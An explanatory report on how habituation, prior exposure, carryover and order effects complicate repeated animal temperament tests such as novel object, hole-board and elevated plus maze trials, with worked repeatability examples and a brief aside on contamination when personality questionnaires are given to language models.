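# Habituation, prior exposure and order effects in repeated animal temperament testing

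## Why temperament tests are repeated, and why repetition causes trouble

Animal temperament, which many biologists call animal personality, means differences in behaviour between individuals that persist over time or across situations. For example, one hen may consistently inspect a strange bucket sooner than the rest of her flock, or one stickleback may consistently be readier than others to attack a rival. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, sorted these differences into five categories that many later studies adopted: boldness (the reaction to risk), exploration (the reaction to anything new), activity, aggressiveness and sociability. Psychologists, animal breeders and pharmacologists have practical reasons to measure these traits, and ecologists want to know whether they affect survival and breeding.

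Many temperament tests present an animal with something unfamiliar. Suppose a researcher hangs a traffic cone in a goat's pen on Monday, and the goat keeps to the far wall for the whole session. On Tuesday the same cone hangs in the same place, and the goat walks past it to the hay. Neither session alone shows whether the goat is timid. An ordinary goat could have stayed away on Monday because a slamming gate had just frightened it, and a timid goat may have walked past the cone on Tuesday because it had learned by then that the cone was harmless.

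### The standard tests

In a novel object test, the researcher places an unfamiliar object near an animal and records approach, contact or avoidance, often as a latency (the number of seconds before the animal first comes close). In an open field test, the researcher puts the animal in a bare, usually unfamiliar arena and records how far it travels and, in rodents, how often it rears, sniffs or defecates. A hole-board is an arena with holes in the floor, and researchers usually measure how long the animal spends with its head in them. The elevated plus maze, used mostly with rats and mice, is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Researchers usually interpret more time on the open arms as less anxiety.

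Small changes in procedure can alter what such a test measures, even when its name stays the same. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, point out that some laboratories place the animal in the open field with no way out, while others open a door from its home cage and let it choose whether to enter. The first version probably measures fear or anxiety, and the second measures something closer to curiosity.

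### Why one score is not enough

A single test score reflects both an animal's lasting traits and its state and surroundings at the time, such as how hungry it was, what it had just heard and how warm the barn was. With one score per animal, a researcher can't tell how much of the difference between two goats would remain a week later. Some researchers still draw conclusions about individual differences from single scores, a practice that *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* discusses as the "individual gambit". To avoid this, researchers have to measure each animal at least twice and see how far the differences between animals last.

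Repeatability puts a number on that. It is the share of all variation in a behaviour that lies between individuals rather than within them:

R = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance of the animals' average levels, and V_within is the variance of each animal's scores around its own average. In a herd where V_between for latency is 30 and V_within is 50 (both in squared seconds), R = 30 / 80, or about 0.38. R would be 1 if each goat behaved identically every time but the goats differed from one another, and 0 if each goat's scores ranged as widely as those of the whole herd. *The mean matters* (Dochtermann and Royauté, 2019) notes that when R is above 0.5, most of the observed variation comes from differences among individuals.

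R is easy to overinterpret. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, stress that it expresses relative, not absolute, consistency. If the day-to-day variance stays at 50 but the goats in a herd are very similar, with V_between at 10, R drops to 0.17, although no goat has become less predictable. The remainder, 1 − R, also combines measurement error with real changes in the animal, including anything it learned from the first test.

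A change in the average is a separate matter from a change in rank order, and people often confuse the two. Here are three imaginary jays, with the seconds each takes to touch an object:

| | Jay A | Jay B | Jay C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Tuesday, if all speed up equally | 5 | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday, if the order reverses | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

When all the jays speed up equally, the average falls by 15 seconds, but A is still the quickest bird, C is still the slowest and the differences between them are unchanged. This is rank-order stability, in which individuals keep their order on a measure from one occasion to the next, whether or not the average changes. When the order reverses, the average stays the same, but each bird's mean over the two days is 40 seconds, so none of the variation lies between birds and R can be no higher than zero. Judging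 stability by the averages alone would therefore misclassify both cases, the first as unstable and the second as stable.

The ordinary formula doesn't fully separate the two either. An analysis of variance on the jays that all speed up gives an R of about 0.75, because it counts the shared drop of 15 seconds as variation within each bird. Adjusting for test day would bring R back to 1. Under the definition of temperament that Réale and colleagues use, trait values may change with age or conditions as long as the differences between individuals largely hold. They cite great tits that explored an unfamiliar room faster the second time, and faster still when the second test followed soon after the first. The trait still shows in the data if every bird speeds up by about the same amount, but the birds' ranking can change if some learn faster than others.

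### How repeatable behaviour is

Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, searched the literature for published estimates of R and found 759 that met their criteria, from 114 studies of 98 species. They excluded domesticated and zoo animals, and studies that reported ordinary correlations instead of R. The average R was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.38). Roughly a third of the variation in behaviour was therefore between individuals, which is strong evidence that animals differ in lasting ways, but each animal's own behaviour also varied considerably.

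Mating behaviour, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable classes of behaviour, and activity, mate preference and migration were the least. Repeatability estimates were higher in the field than in the laboratory, which surprised Bell and colleagues because conditions vary more outdoors. For mate preference, they suggested that a female who has inspected several males in the first trial knows more about the available males by the second and may adjust her choice, in which case the first trial changed the preference that the second was meant to confirm.

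Bell and colleagues compared repeatability over intervals of less than a year with repeatability over longer ones, and at first found no difference. When they excluded two very large studies, repeatability was clearly higher over short intervals. One of the excluded studies covered 972 fruit flies at short intervals and found low repeatability, and the other covered 1,318 kestrels across years and found an R of 0.58. The remaining studies averaged 39 animals. Higher repeatability over short intervals is plausible, because an animal measured twice in a month is likely to be of similar age, size and condition both times. A year is a crude dividing line, though, because it is several lifetimes for a cricket but a small part of one for an elephant seal.

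This result is hard to interpret for tests of novelty, because a short interval keeps the animal's age and condition much the same but also leaves the first test fresh in its memory. The survey also contains little data on novelty. Of its 759 estimates, 475 were for courtship and mate preference, and only seven were for exploratory behaviour, from one study of great tits and one of chaffinches. Bell and colleagues checked whether R changed with the number of times researchers measured each animal, partly because animals might habituate, and found no relationship. But that finding comes mostly from behaviour such as calling and courting, where researchers are not testing the response to novelty, and most of the studies stopped at two measurements.

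### The dilemma

A claim about a trait needs at least two measurements, but strictly speaking, a test of the response to novelty can be used only once on each animal. Takola, Krause and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty at second glance*, describe the choice researchers face when they repeat a novel object test. The animal may have habituated to the object if they use the same one again, but if they use a different one, it may be responding to that object's particular features.

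Many researchers change the object between tests. *Personality traits affect learning performance in dwarf goats (Capra hircus)* tested each goat with a traffic cone and then, 14 days later, a medicine ball. But animals can respond differently to two equally new objects. Réale and colleagues report that wild chipmunks ignored a small ball, even pushing it aside to get at the seeds underneath, but hesitated for long and varying times before a pair of wool socks. The socks may have looked or felt more like a predator. A researcher who presented the ball first and the socks second might have concluded that chipmunks have no stable response to novelty.

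Repeating the test many times does not solve the problem. The biologist Peter Biro tested damselfish twice a day for a week and found that their activity was not repeatable during the first few trials, while the tank was still strange to them, but became repeatable after about four. He recommended at least ten observations per animal. Edwards, Winney and colleagues (2013), in *Do rapid assays predict repeatability in labile (behavioural) traits?*, replied that the later trials measured a different trait rather than the same trait with less noise, because movement reflects exploration in a strange tank and general activity in a familiar one. This seems the better interpretation if the aim is to study responses to novelty, although Biro's advice still makes sense for someone who wants to know how active a fish normally is. Ten trials is also a lot to ask outside the laboratory. Edwards and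 colleagues calculate from the data of Bell and colleagues that field studies averaged 2.4 measurements per animal.

Repeated novel object tests pick up lasting differences between individuals. Takola and colleagues pooled 254 estimates from 113 studies and found an average consistency of 0.47, with 0.52 for short-term studies and 0.44 for long-term ones. Whether the object changed, the time between tests, and the interaction of the two together explained only 3% of the variation between results, so neither choice ruins the test on average. However, results varied widely even within a species, and small samples make single studies hard to interpret. In *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context*, the latency to approach a novel object had a repeatability (R) of 0.00 in 11 pinyon jays and 0.47 in 12 nutcrackers, but the confidence intervals overlap.

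Repetition may undermine the open field test more than other tests. *Bridging human and animal personality* compares five tests, each given at two time points. Repeatability was 0.355 for the most repeatable test and −0.011, effectively zero, for the open field. Time point accounted for over 20% of the variation in open field behaviour, but less than 10% in each of the other tests.

Even when R is fairly high, it can be unclear what has stayed stable. Carter and colleagues borrow an analogy from psychology in which the researcher is an archer, reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is how close they land to the centre of the target. Repeatability measures only the clustering. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, individual birds' responses to a novel object had an R of 0.52 over time, but their responses in the control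 condition had an R of 0.43. Much of what persisted seems to have been how each bird generally behaved in the set-up, whether or not it contained anything new. In models that also took account of ecological and other factors, R was 0.61 for the novel object test and 0.27 for the difference between test and control. Some of this large drop is expected, because a difference score contains the noise of both measurements.

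### What can change a second score

Several distinct things can make Tuesday's score differ from Monday's, and they call for different remedies.

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is due to learning, not to fatigue or sensory adaptation. A goat has habituated to a cone if it ignores the cone the fifth time it appears because nothing happened the first four times, but not if it is just too tired to move away.

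Prior exposure is any earlier contact with a test, its items or something similar, inside or outside the study. *Prior experience of captivity affects behavioural responses to ‘novel’ environments* (Kluen et al., 2022) describes tests on 56 wild great tits caught in Finland, 26 of which had already spent time in the same research station for unrelated experiments. The tests were new to all the birds, but those that had been in captivity before explored more, especially the young ones. A researcher who did not know the birds' history could easily have mistaken this effect of experience for a difference in temperament.

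A carryover effect is the influence of an earlier test on behaviour in a later one. Kluen et al. cite an experiment in which bold trout that lost staged fights became slower to approach a novel object, while shy trout that won became bolder. If a study ran an aggression test before a novel object test, the result of the fight would affect the boldness scores.

An order effect is a difference in results that depends on the sequence of the tests. For example, mice tested in the open field first might travel farther in it than mice tested in the plus maze first. Carryover from the maze could explain the difference, but so could age, because the second group was older when it reached the open field.

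That last possibility is a period effect, a change between testing occasions that would occur regardless of any earlier test. Lambs tested in spring and again in autumn grow between the tests, and would have grown just as much without the first one. When a single group gets the same test twice, habituation and a period effect can produce the same drop in the average score.

### Questionnaires for language models

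Similar problems arise when researchers give personality questionnaires to language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. The researcher types in a statement such as "I enjoy meeting new people", asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and scores the replies with the key written for human respondents. Earlier contact with the questionnaire can affect a model's answers in two ways. The first is through training, when developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numerical settings, which carry over into every later conversation. If that text included the questionnaire, or discussions of how to score it, the test is contaminated, which is a form of prior exposure. The second is through the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation. A model that has just rated itself 5 for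 sociability still has that rating in its context when it answers the next item, so one answer can affect another, much as the trout's lost fight affected its next test. Opening a new conversation normally clears the context but does not undo the effects of training.

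## What makes an object novel, and what happens when it returns

Whether a stimulus is novel depends on what the individual animal has encountered before. A traffic cone is new to a goat from a hill farm but familiar to one that grew up beside roadworks, so the same test can measure the response to novelty in the first goat and something else in the second. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, a stimulus triggers novelty detection when it matches nothing in memory, and the encounter then begins to form the memory that will make it familiar. Researchers therefore can't know how novel an object is to an animal without knowing the animal's history.

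Laboratory researchers often know what their animals have experienced, because the animals have lived in the laboratory all their lives. People who test wild animals usually have to assume that the test is equally new to all of them. Kluen et al. call this assumption the "gambit of prior experience", and their results with great tits show that it can be badly wrong. Some of the birds had previously spent between 2 and 29 days at the research station, in housing boxes much like the ones they returned to. The researchers counted how often each bird hopped or flew during two minutes in a room with artificial trees, and again in a cage. Among birds in their first winter, experienced birds made an estimated eight or nine times as many movements as inexperienced ones, although the 95% interval runs from about twice to more than forty times as many. Among adults, previous captivity made almost no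 difference.

Experience of this kind can also raise repeatability. A bird has the same past at both tests, so its experience shifts both scores in the same direction and adds to V_between. When Kluen et al. adjusted for captivity, the repeatability of exploration fell to 0.12, with an interval that reached almost to zero.

However, the birds were not randomly assigned to captivity. Bold birds may visit baited traps more readily, and their boldness would then explain both the captures and the exploring. Kluen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because exploration increased with the number of days in captivity but not with the number of captures. Their argument has some force, but it remains unclear what the experienced birds had learned. If captivity had made them calmer, one might expect them to breathe more slowly when held, and they did not.

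### What habituation is

An animal will often react less when the same object returns. The usual explanation is habituation, which this report defined earlier following the standard definition in *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009). That definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, rules out sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue and motor fatigue.

The exclusions matter because motor fatigue and sensory adaptation also make scores fall. Motor fatigue is tiredness in the muscles, while sensory adaptation is a weaker response in the sense organ itself, as when a person stops smelling the paint in a room after a few minutes. A researcher can check for both by presenting something else. If a goat that no longer backs away from a cone still backs away from an umbrella, its legs are not too tired and its eyes are working. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation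 of reinforcer effectiveness*, suggest the same kind of check for telling habituation from satiation. This is useful for the many novel object tests that put the object beside food, because a bird that has just eaten may be slow to approach whether or not the object bothers it.

The definition of habituation is based on a list of characteristics that Thompson and Spencer published in 1966, after finding the same regularities across many experiments. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces the list. The 2009 paper came out of a meeting in August 2007, where researchers reviewed the list, substantially changed only a few points, and added one about long-term habituation, for a total of ten.

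The first characteristic is the shape of the decline, which Thompson and Spencer described as usually a negative exponential, steep at first and then flatter. If each showing of the cone halves a goat's reaction, so that it scores 40, 20, 10 and 5, more than half of the total drop falls between the first showing and the second. Unfortunately, many temperament studies use only those two showings.

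### What time and surroundings do to a habituated response

If the researcher takes the cone away, the goat's reaction will recover at least partly. This is called spontaneous recovery, and it is why researchers leave days or weeks between tests. But in Lloyd and colleagues' version of the list, an animal that has been through several rounds of habituation and recovery habituates faster or more deeply each time. A goat might hesitate for 40 seconds on two successive Mondays, but lose interest after ten minutes the first time and after two minutes the second. A researcher who recorded only the first approach in each session would miss this change.

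Some effects of repetition also last for hours, days or weeks, and Rankin and colleagues added this long-term habituation to the list. There is no standard interval after which an object becomes new again. The length of the first session can also matter, because further repetition still has effects, such as delaying recovery, after the visible response has reached its lowest level. Two goats may both be ignoring the cone by the tenth minute, but if the researcher removes it from one pen and leaves it in the other overnight, they will probably react differently the following week.

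Animals habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, and a very intense stimulus may produce no measurable decline in response at all. This makes it hard to choose an object for repeated tests. A small ball on the floor frightens few animals but quickly loses whatever effect it had, while an umbrella that springs open will probably still work a week later but mostly measures fear. The same object can also be mild for one animal and alarming for another, which is one reason individuals differ in how fast they habituate.

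In dishabituation, a different stimulus brings back the response to the original one. If a goat has stopped backing away from a cone, a gate slamming just before the cone's third appearance may make the goat back away from it again. The effect weakens if the gate keeps slamming. Unless someone recorded the noise, the renewed response would look like spontaneous recovery or poor memory of the cone in a retest.

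Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be specific to the context where it occurred. A goat that ignores the cone in its home pen may therefore react to it in an unfamiliar one. Moving animals to a different pen between tests could restore part of the response, even with the same object.

### When the response grows

Repeated stimulation can also make a response stronger, which is called sensitization. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that habituation and sensitization develop independently in the central nervous system and interact to produce the behaviour we observe. In this dual-process theory, habituation weakens the pathway from a particular stimulus to its response, while sensitization raises the animal's general arousal and so can also strengthen its responses to other stimuli.

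Fright at the first showing can hide habituation in a retest. Suppose habituation alone would take a goat's reaction from 10 to 7 to 5 over three showings, but the fright of the first showing adds 3 points to the second reaction and 1 point to the third. The goat then scores 10, 10 and 6. A researcher who stopped after two showings would conclude that the goat had learned nothing, when habituation and fright had cancelled each other out. If only the timid goats took fright, their scores would stay high while the other goats' scores fell, and the differences between animals would look larger at the second showing than at the first.

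Groves and Thompson's theory treats dishabituation as a case of sensitization, in which the slamming gate leaves the goat's habituation to the cone intact but strengthens its response by raising its arousal. Steiner and Barry (2014) dispute this in *The mechanism of dishabituation*. In their earlier experiments, they measured the electrodermal orienting reflex, a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance when something catches the attention, and found that dishabituation was independent of sensitization, at least for stimuli of no particular importance. If the gate does act through general arousal, the goat should react more strongly to everything for a while, and a researcher could detect the problem by also presenting a familiar object. If dishabituation works in another way, a normal reaction to the familiar object would not prove that the response to the cone was undisturbed.

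A rise in scores alone is weak evidence of sensitization. In *Behavioral changes in thoroughbred horses following pre-training*, 25 horses trotted, galloped and bucked more in their second novel object test than in their first, and spent less time standing alert. Sensitization might explain the extra movement, but so might a few weeks of training, and the drop in alertness would be expected if the horses had become used to being tested.

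### The same object, a different one or a similar one

Retesting animals with the same object keeps its size, colour and smell constant, so any change in the score is due to the animal or the conditions. But *EthoCRED*, a framework for judging studies of how pollutants affect behaviour, warns that an animal may learn to recognise the object, so that its score no longer reflects the same motivation as in the first trial.

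Using a different object in each test makes novelty easier to preserve, but then the object changes between tests as well as the animal. *Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age* used objects that differed in shape, size, colour and texture to avoid habituation. The object was a mirror in week 14, a mechanical dog in week 22 and a moving bed sheet in week 26. All of these were probably new to the animals, but a young wolf may take its reflection for another wolf, and moving objects are known to frighten animals more. The paper acknowledges that the mirror was controversial and reports analyses with and without it. Comparing the species is fairly safe, since dogs and wolves met the same objects in the same weeks. A change in one animal between week 14 and week 22 is much harder to interpret, because the animal was older and the object was of a different kind.

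As a compromise, many researchers retest with an object that is different but similar. Habituation to one object can spread to others that resemble it, which is called stimulus generalization. How far it spreads depends on what the animal perceives as similar, which may differ from what the researcher intended.

Corgan, Grandin and Matlock (2021), in *Evaluating the Reaction to a Complex Rotated Object*, tested how 20 young horses react to a familiar object after it is rotated. The object was a child's plastic playset with a slide and a swing. Over three days, handlers led each horse 15 times through an empty barn alley, then 15 times past the playset. For the next three days, some horses passed the playset in the same position, and the others passed it turned by 90 degrees. An observer scored each pass from video, from 0 (no reaction) to 3 (stepping sideways, backing up or jumping away).

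Horses that saw the playset unchanged scored on average 1.75 points lower on the first of these later passes than on their first encounter with it. Horses that saw it turned scored 0.08 points higher, so their first reaction had returned in full. The turned playset also seems to have taken them as long to get used to as the original. On their fourth pass, their reaction was no weaker than on the fourth pass of the first round, although they had walked past the same playset 15 times in between. After that, the differences between the groups became less consistent.

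The study was small, one person scored the videos, and the results can't show whether the horses recognised the playset. A horse could have recognised it and reacted because it had changed, which would be surprise (a mismatch with what the horse expected) rather than novelty. Either way, a researcher would have been wrong to assume that the horses were used to the playset.

### How new is partly new?

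Most mathematical models of novelty cannot represent an object that is partly new, because they work by counting. They keep a tally, C(s), of how often an individual has met a stimulus s, and turn it into an estimated frequency:

p(s) = (C(s) + ε) / (T + |S|ε)

Here T is the total number of observations, |S| is the number of different stimuli, and ε is a positive number that keeps the frequency of an unseen stimulus above zero. Novelty is N(s) = −log p(s). It is high for a stimulus the individual has never met, drops quickly over the first few encounters and changes little after that.

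To count how often a stimulus has appeared, the model needs a rule for when two stimuli are the same. Becker, Modirshanechi and Gerstner (2026), in *Representational similarity modulates neural and behavioral signatures of novelty*, illustrate the problem with an observer who sees stripes at an angle of 45° and then at 60°. If the model counts patterns as different when they are more than 10° apart, the second pattern is completely new, but if the limit is 20°, it is an exact repeat, and neither result is plausible.

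Their own model replaces the separate tallies with overlapping components. Each component responds most strongly to one reference stimulus, and less strongly to others the more they differ from it. The familiarity of a stimulus is

p(s) = Σ w_j k_j(s)

where k_j(s) is how strongly the stimulus activates component j, and w_j is a weight that grows when the individual meets things that activate that component. Novelty is still −log p(s). Two stimuli that activate the same components share their familiarity, and the more components they share, the less new the second one is.

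Take four components centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, each of which falls to zero 45° away from its centre. At the start they all have a weight of 0.25. With ε set to 1, a single look at the 45° pattern raises the weight of the 45° component to 0.4 and lowers the others to 0.2. A pattern at 60° activates the 45° component at two thirds of its full strength and the 90° component at one third, so its familiarity is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.33. The same calculation for other patterns, leaving out a constant that would add the same amount to every novelty value, gives:

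| Second pattern | Difference from the first | Familiarity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | none | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 15° | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 85° | 40° | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| 135° | 90° | 0.20 | 1.61 |

On this scale, the 60° pattern lies about a quarter of the way from an exact repeat to a completely unrelated pattern, and the 85° pattern about 85%. In the model, how new the second object is depends on how much it activates components that the first one has already strengthened.

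The model also allows for forgetting by shrinking the record of past encounters by a fixed fraction at each step. If a goat's record shrank by a tenth every day, 23% of one encounter would be left after two weeks. A longer delay can therefore offset greater similarity to some extent, so an object that closely resembles the first may be as novel after a month as a very different one is the next day.

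Becker and colleagues applied the model to two existing mouse datasets, one on responses in the visual cortex to images made up of many striped patches and one on how mice explore an unfamiliar environment. In both, similarity to what the mice had already met affected the response, which is good evidence that brains do not simply sort stimuli into old and new. But these results can't be used to score the novelty of a medicine ball, because the score would depend on which components the modeller chooses and how wide they are. For example, if a horse's components correspond to whole objects, the turned playset is familiar, but if they correspond to outlines and patches of colour as seen from the alley, most of it is new. The horses' behaviour fits the second possibility better.

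The only way to find out whether a second object is novel to the animals in a temperament test is to test their reactions, much as Corgan and colleagues did. A researcher can let one group get used to object A, then show half of them object B and the other half object A again. If both halves react equally weakly, the animals did not respond to B as new. Few researchers run this check before using A and B as a pair.

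### Why similar repeatability can have different causes

Despite these complications, Takola and colleagues found that the choice of object and the interval between tests explained very little of the variation in repeatability, which averaged 0.47.

Their meta-analysis, however, compares studies and is not an experiment, and researchers chose objects to suit their species and schedule. Takola and colleagues report that most short-term studies used different objects, whereas long-term studies used the same object or a different one about equally often. Researchers seem to have avoided repeating an object when habituation was most likely to be a problem, so the figures are weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had repeated it.

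The same level of consistency can arise in different ways. Suppose the time goats in a herd take to approach an object has a variance of 100. Lasting differences in how readily the goats move about or feed account for 27 of this, differences in their response to novelty for 20, and differences in their response to features of the particular object, such as its colour or smell, for 20. The remaining 33 is noise.

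If the researcher uses two unrelated objects that are equally new, the tests share the general differences and the response to novelty, and their correlation is (27 + 20) / 100 = 0.47. If the researcher uses the same object twice, the tests share the general differences and the response to that object instead. The response to novelty may have disappeared by the second test, but if other variation of the same size replaces it, the correlation is again 0.47. The correlations therefore can't show that only the tests with different objects measured the response to novelty twice.

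The most recent large dataset on birds points in a similar direction. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* covered 1,439 birds of 136 species and measured how long each took to touch familiar food, with and without a novel object beside it. Repeatability across the two conditions was 0.44, so birds that were slow to feed beside a novel object also tended to be slow without one.

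The study's objects were also partly new by design. Each round used a different object, about two weeks after the last, but all of them contained blue, yellow, green and red, had some shiny parts and measured between a third and a half of the bird's own size. These shared features make the objects comparable, but they also make habituation to one object more likely to carry over to the next. In the first round 65% of the birds touched the food next to the object, and in the second round 75% did. Habituation could explain the increase, but only 639 birds took part in the second round, so the two percentages describe different groups. The researchers note that some kinds of bird may habituate so quickly that their responses look less repeatable, and that the study's sample was not suited to testing this.

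Each round consisted of a test with the object and a control without it, usually on separate days. Unexpectedly, in one analysis birds took about 32 seconds longer to feed in the second trial of a round than in the first. The researchers thought sensitization unlikely with so few trials so far apart, and suspected an artefact because 60% of the first trials were controls. The effect disappeared when they left out domesticated birds, so I would give it little weight either way.

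Takola and colleagues found that researchers who place the object near food mostly call the trait neophobia, the avoidance of new things, while those who place it in a neutral spot call it boldness, exploration or neophilia, an attraction to new things. They recommend "object neophobia" for tests near food or other resources and "object neophilia" for tests in a neutral setting. These terms are clearer, but using them doesn't establish that an animal's behaviour depends on novelty.

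### Does head-dipping measure an attraction to novelty?

Pharmacologists commonly treat a rat that often puts its head into the holes of a hole-board, a standard test, as attracted to novelty. Brown and Nemes (2008) examined this interpretation in *The exploratory behaviour of rats in the hole-board apparatus*. If the interpretation is right, rats should dip their heads less often as the board becomes familiar, and more often when there is something new under the holes.

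Sixteen rats, eight of each sex, spent ten minutes a day on the board from Monday to Friday for two weeks. The holes had nothing beneath them in the first week, and in the second a different object, such as a rubber ball or a plastic star, lay about 20 centimetres below each one. Head-dipping was high in the first session, fell over the next two and then stayed fairly level, as the novelty account predicts. But the objects made no overall difference to head-dipping.

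Meanwhile the rats spent more and more time in the middle of the board during the first week. Rats normally avoid open spaces, so this suggests they were becoming less afraid. Their total movement did not change, which makes tiredness an unlikely explanation for the drop in head-dipping. Brown and Nemes concluded that the early head-dips were probably attempts to find a way out, and that the rats made fewer of them as their fear declined. If so, frequent dipping in the first session was more a sign of fear than of curiosity.

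An older experiment with mice supports them. Mice that had already been on the board with a solid floor covering the holes dipped their heads as little on their next visit as mice that had encountered the holes before. The holes were new to them, so familiarity with the rest of the apparatus was apparently enough to reduce dipping. But familiarity may also have carried over from the covered board to the very similar uncovered one, so this result alone does not rule out the novelty account.

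The test with the objects has weaknesses too. Every rat was tested on the empty board first, so a continuing decline in head-dipping could have hidden some extra interest in the objects. A large hidden effect seems unlikely, since head-dipping had levelled off by the third session. A bigger problem is that the same objects stayed in place for all five days, so they were new only on the first. They were also dimly lit and some way below the holes, so the rats may not have seen them well.

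Head-dipping also rose slightly towards the end of the fortnight. Brown and Nemes accept that by then the rats may have been calm enough to look through the holes out of interest. They cite an experiment in which an anxiety-reducing drug made rats dip less under very bright light and more under normal light, which fits the idea that frightened rats dip to escape and calm rats dip to look around. Rats might therefore have dipped to escape on the first Monday and to look around by the second Friday. Female rats dipped more than males, and neither repetition nor the objects changed that difference, so a difference between animals can persist while the reason for the behaviour changes.

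## When the second test measures something different: the elevated plus maze

On the hole-board, researchers must infer from indirect signs why a rat dips its head and whether the reason has changed between sessions. The elevated plus maze allows a more direct check, because certain drugs change how rats behave on their first visit but mostly not on their second.

The maze stands about half a metre above the floor. A rat new to the maze has reason to explore the open arms, but also to stay out of them, because rats avoid exposed places. Researchers usually leave the rat there for five minutes and record the percentage of time it spends on the open arms and the percentage of its arm entries that are into them. Benzodiazepines, the class of calming drugs that includes Valium, raise both percentages in rats that are new to the maze, which is one of the main reasons researchers treat open-arm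 scores as a measure of anxiety.

### One-trial tolerance

File (1990), in *One-trial tolerance to the anxiolytic effects of chlordiazepoxide in the plus-maze*, found that the benzodiazepine chlordiazepoxide had its usual effect on rats' first visit to the maze but none on their second. Rats given the drug only before their second visit also failed to respond, so the loss of effect did not depend on earlier exposure to the drug.

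The name "one-trial tolerance" is therefore a little misleading. Tolerance normally means that a drug loses its effect because of repeated doses. Rats usually need about three weeks of daily injections before benzodiazepines stop reducing their anxiety, but here five minutes in the maze appeared to have the same effect.

File, Mabbutt and Hitchcott (1990), in *Characterisation of the phenomenon of "one-trial tolerance" to the anxiolytic effect*, followed three groups of eight rats through three daily trials. The average percentage of time on the open arms was:

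| Injection before each trial | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water every day | 16.2 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Chlordiazepoxide every day | 40.5 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
| Chlordiazepoxide twice, then water | 38.6 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

The undrugged rats' average hardly moved. A temperament researcher who had tested only those rats would have seen no sign of habituation or sensitization, and might well have concluded that the maze can be repeated safely. The drugged rats show that something had changed after all. (Their partial recovery on trial 3 is probably noise, since it was not significantly different from the undrugged rats' score.)

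File and colleagues argued that the maze can't simply have become less frightening, because undrugged rats would then have ventured out more on their second visit. But their scores could stay the same if their interest in the open arms fell as much as their fear. As a made-up example, suppose the percentage of time a rat spends on the open arms is its interest in them minus its fear of them. On the first visit its interest is 50 and its fear is 34, so it scores 16. A drug that removes 24 points of fear raises the score to 40. By the second visit, the rat's interest has dropped to 20 because it has already seen the open arms, and its fear has dropped to 4 because nothing bad happened there. Without the drug, it scores 16 again. The same drug can now remove only 4 points of fear, which raises the score to 20 at most.

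Real rats may or may not behave this way, but the example shows why a stable average is weak evidence that a test still measures the same thing. The score depended on a strong conflict between interest and fear on the first visit, but mostly reflected a lack of interest on the second.

### What the rats learned

File and colleagues also tested how long the effect lasts. All the rats received chlordiazepoxide twice, one or two weeks apart, but only some were put in the maze after the first injection. At both intervals, these rats spent a significantly smaller share of their second test on the open arms than the rats that were new to the maze. An effect that lasts two weeks suggests that the rats had learned something.

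The learning carried over between mazes, so using a different material for the second maze would not have solved the problem. Rats that first visited a metal maze and then a wooden one still lost their response to the drug, while the undrugged rats' scores again stayed level.

Rats that made their first visit on ten times the usual dose of chlordiazepoxide were an exception, because a normal dose still worked on them the next day. They spent roughly 32 to 42% of their time on the open arms, against about 8% for undrugged rats. Benzodiazepines impair memory, so File and colleagues suggested that the rats had forgotten their first visit. The large dose was also strongly sedative, but rats that had moved around normally on the first visit responded no differently from those that had barely moved. But no group received the large dose without visiting the maze, so the experiment can't rule out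 that the dose itself affected the rats' response the next day.

To find out which part of the visit mattered, File and colleagues shut some rats in a closed arm for five minutes and kept others on an open arm. The next day, chlordiazepoxide worked in the closed-arm rats but not in the open-arm rats. The researchers concluded that being on an open arm was the crucial experience.

### Do the two trials measure separate kinds of anxiety?

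Three years later, researchers gave rats two trials in the maze and applied factor analysis to the scores. This method is used to find a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain why some measures rise and fall together. Open-arm time and open-arm entries belonged to one factor in trial 1 and a different factor in trial 2. Entries into the closed arms, a measure of general activity, formed a single factor across both trials, as did time in the central square.

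The researchers suggested that rats may feel a different kind of fear in the second trial than in the first. In their view, a rat new to the maze is generally anxious, but within five minutes it develops a specific phobia of the open arms, which benzodiazepines do little to reduce. They also found that another benzodiazepine, diazepam, lost its effect in the second trial when the trials lasted five minutes but kept it when they lasted ten. They took this to mean that the phobia fades if the rat stays in the maze long enough.

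The factor analysis is weaker support for this idea than it seems. Its last step, called rotation, lines the factors up with clusters of measures to make them easier to interpret. The most common version forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so factors for trial 1 and trial 2 come out as independent even if the rats' scores are not. When researchers in Mannheim, Germany, later tested undrugged rats twice, 14 days apart and in different rooms, the two open-arm times were correlated, at 0.48.

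A correlation of that size can be easy to miss in a factor analysis. Suppose open-arm time and open-arm entries correlate 0.9 within each trial, and every measure from trial 1 correlates 0.48 with every measure from trial 2. If a researcher extracts two factors and rotates them in this way, each measure correlates 0.94 with the factor for its own trial and about 0.26 with the factor for the other trial. Many researchers would disregard a value that low. The two trials would then look separate, even though rats that ventured onto the open arms more in trial 1 also tended to do so in trial 2.

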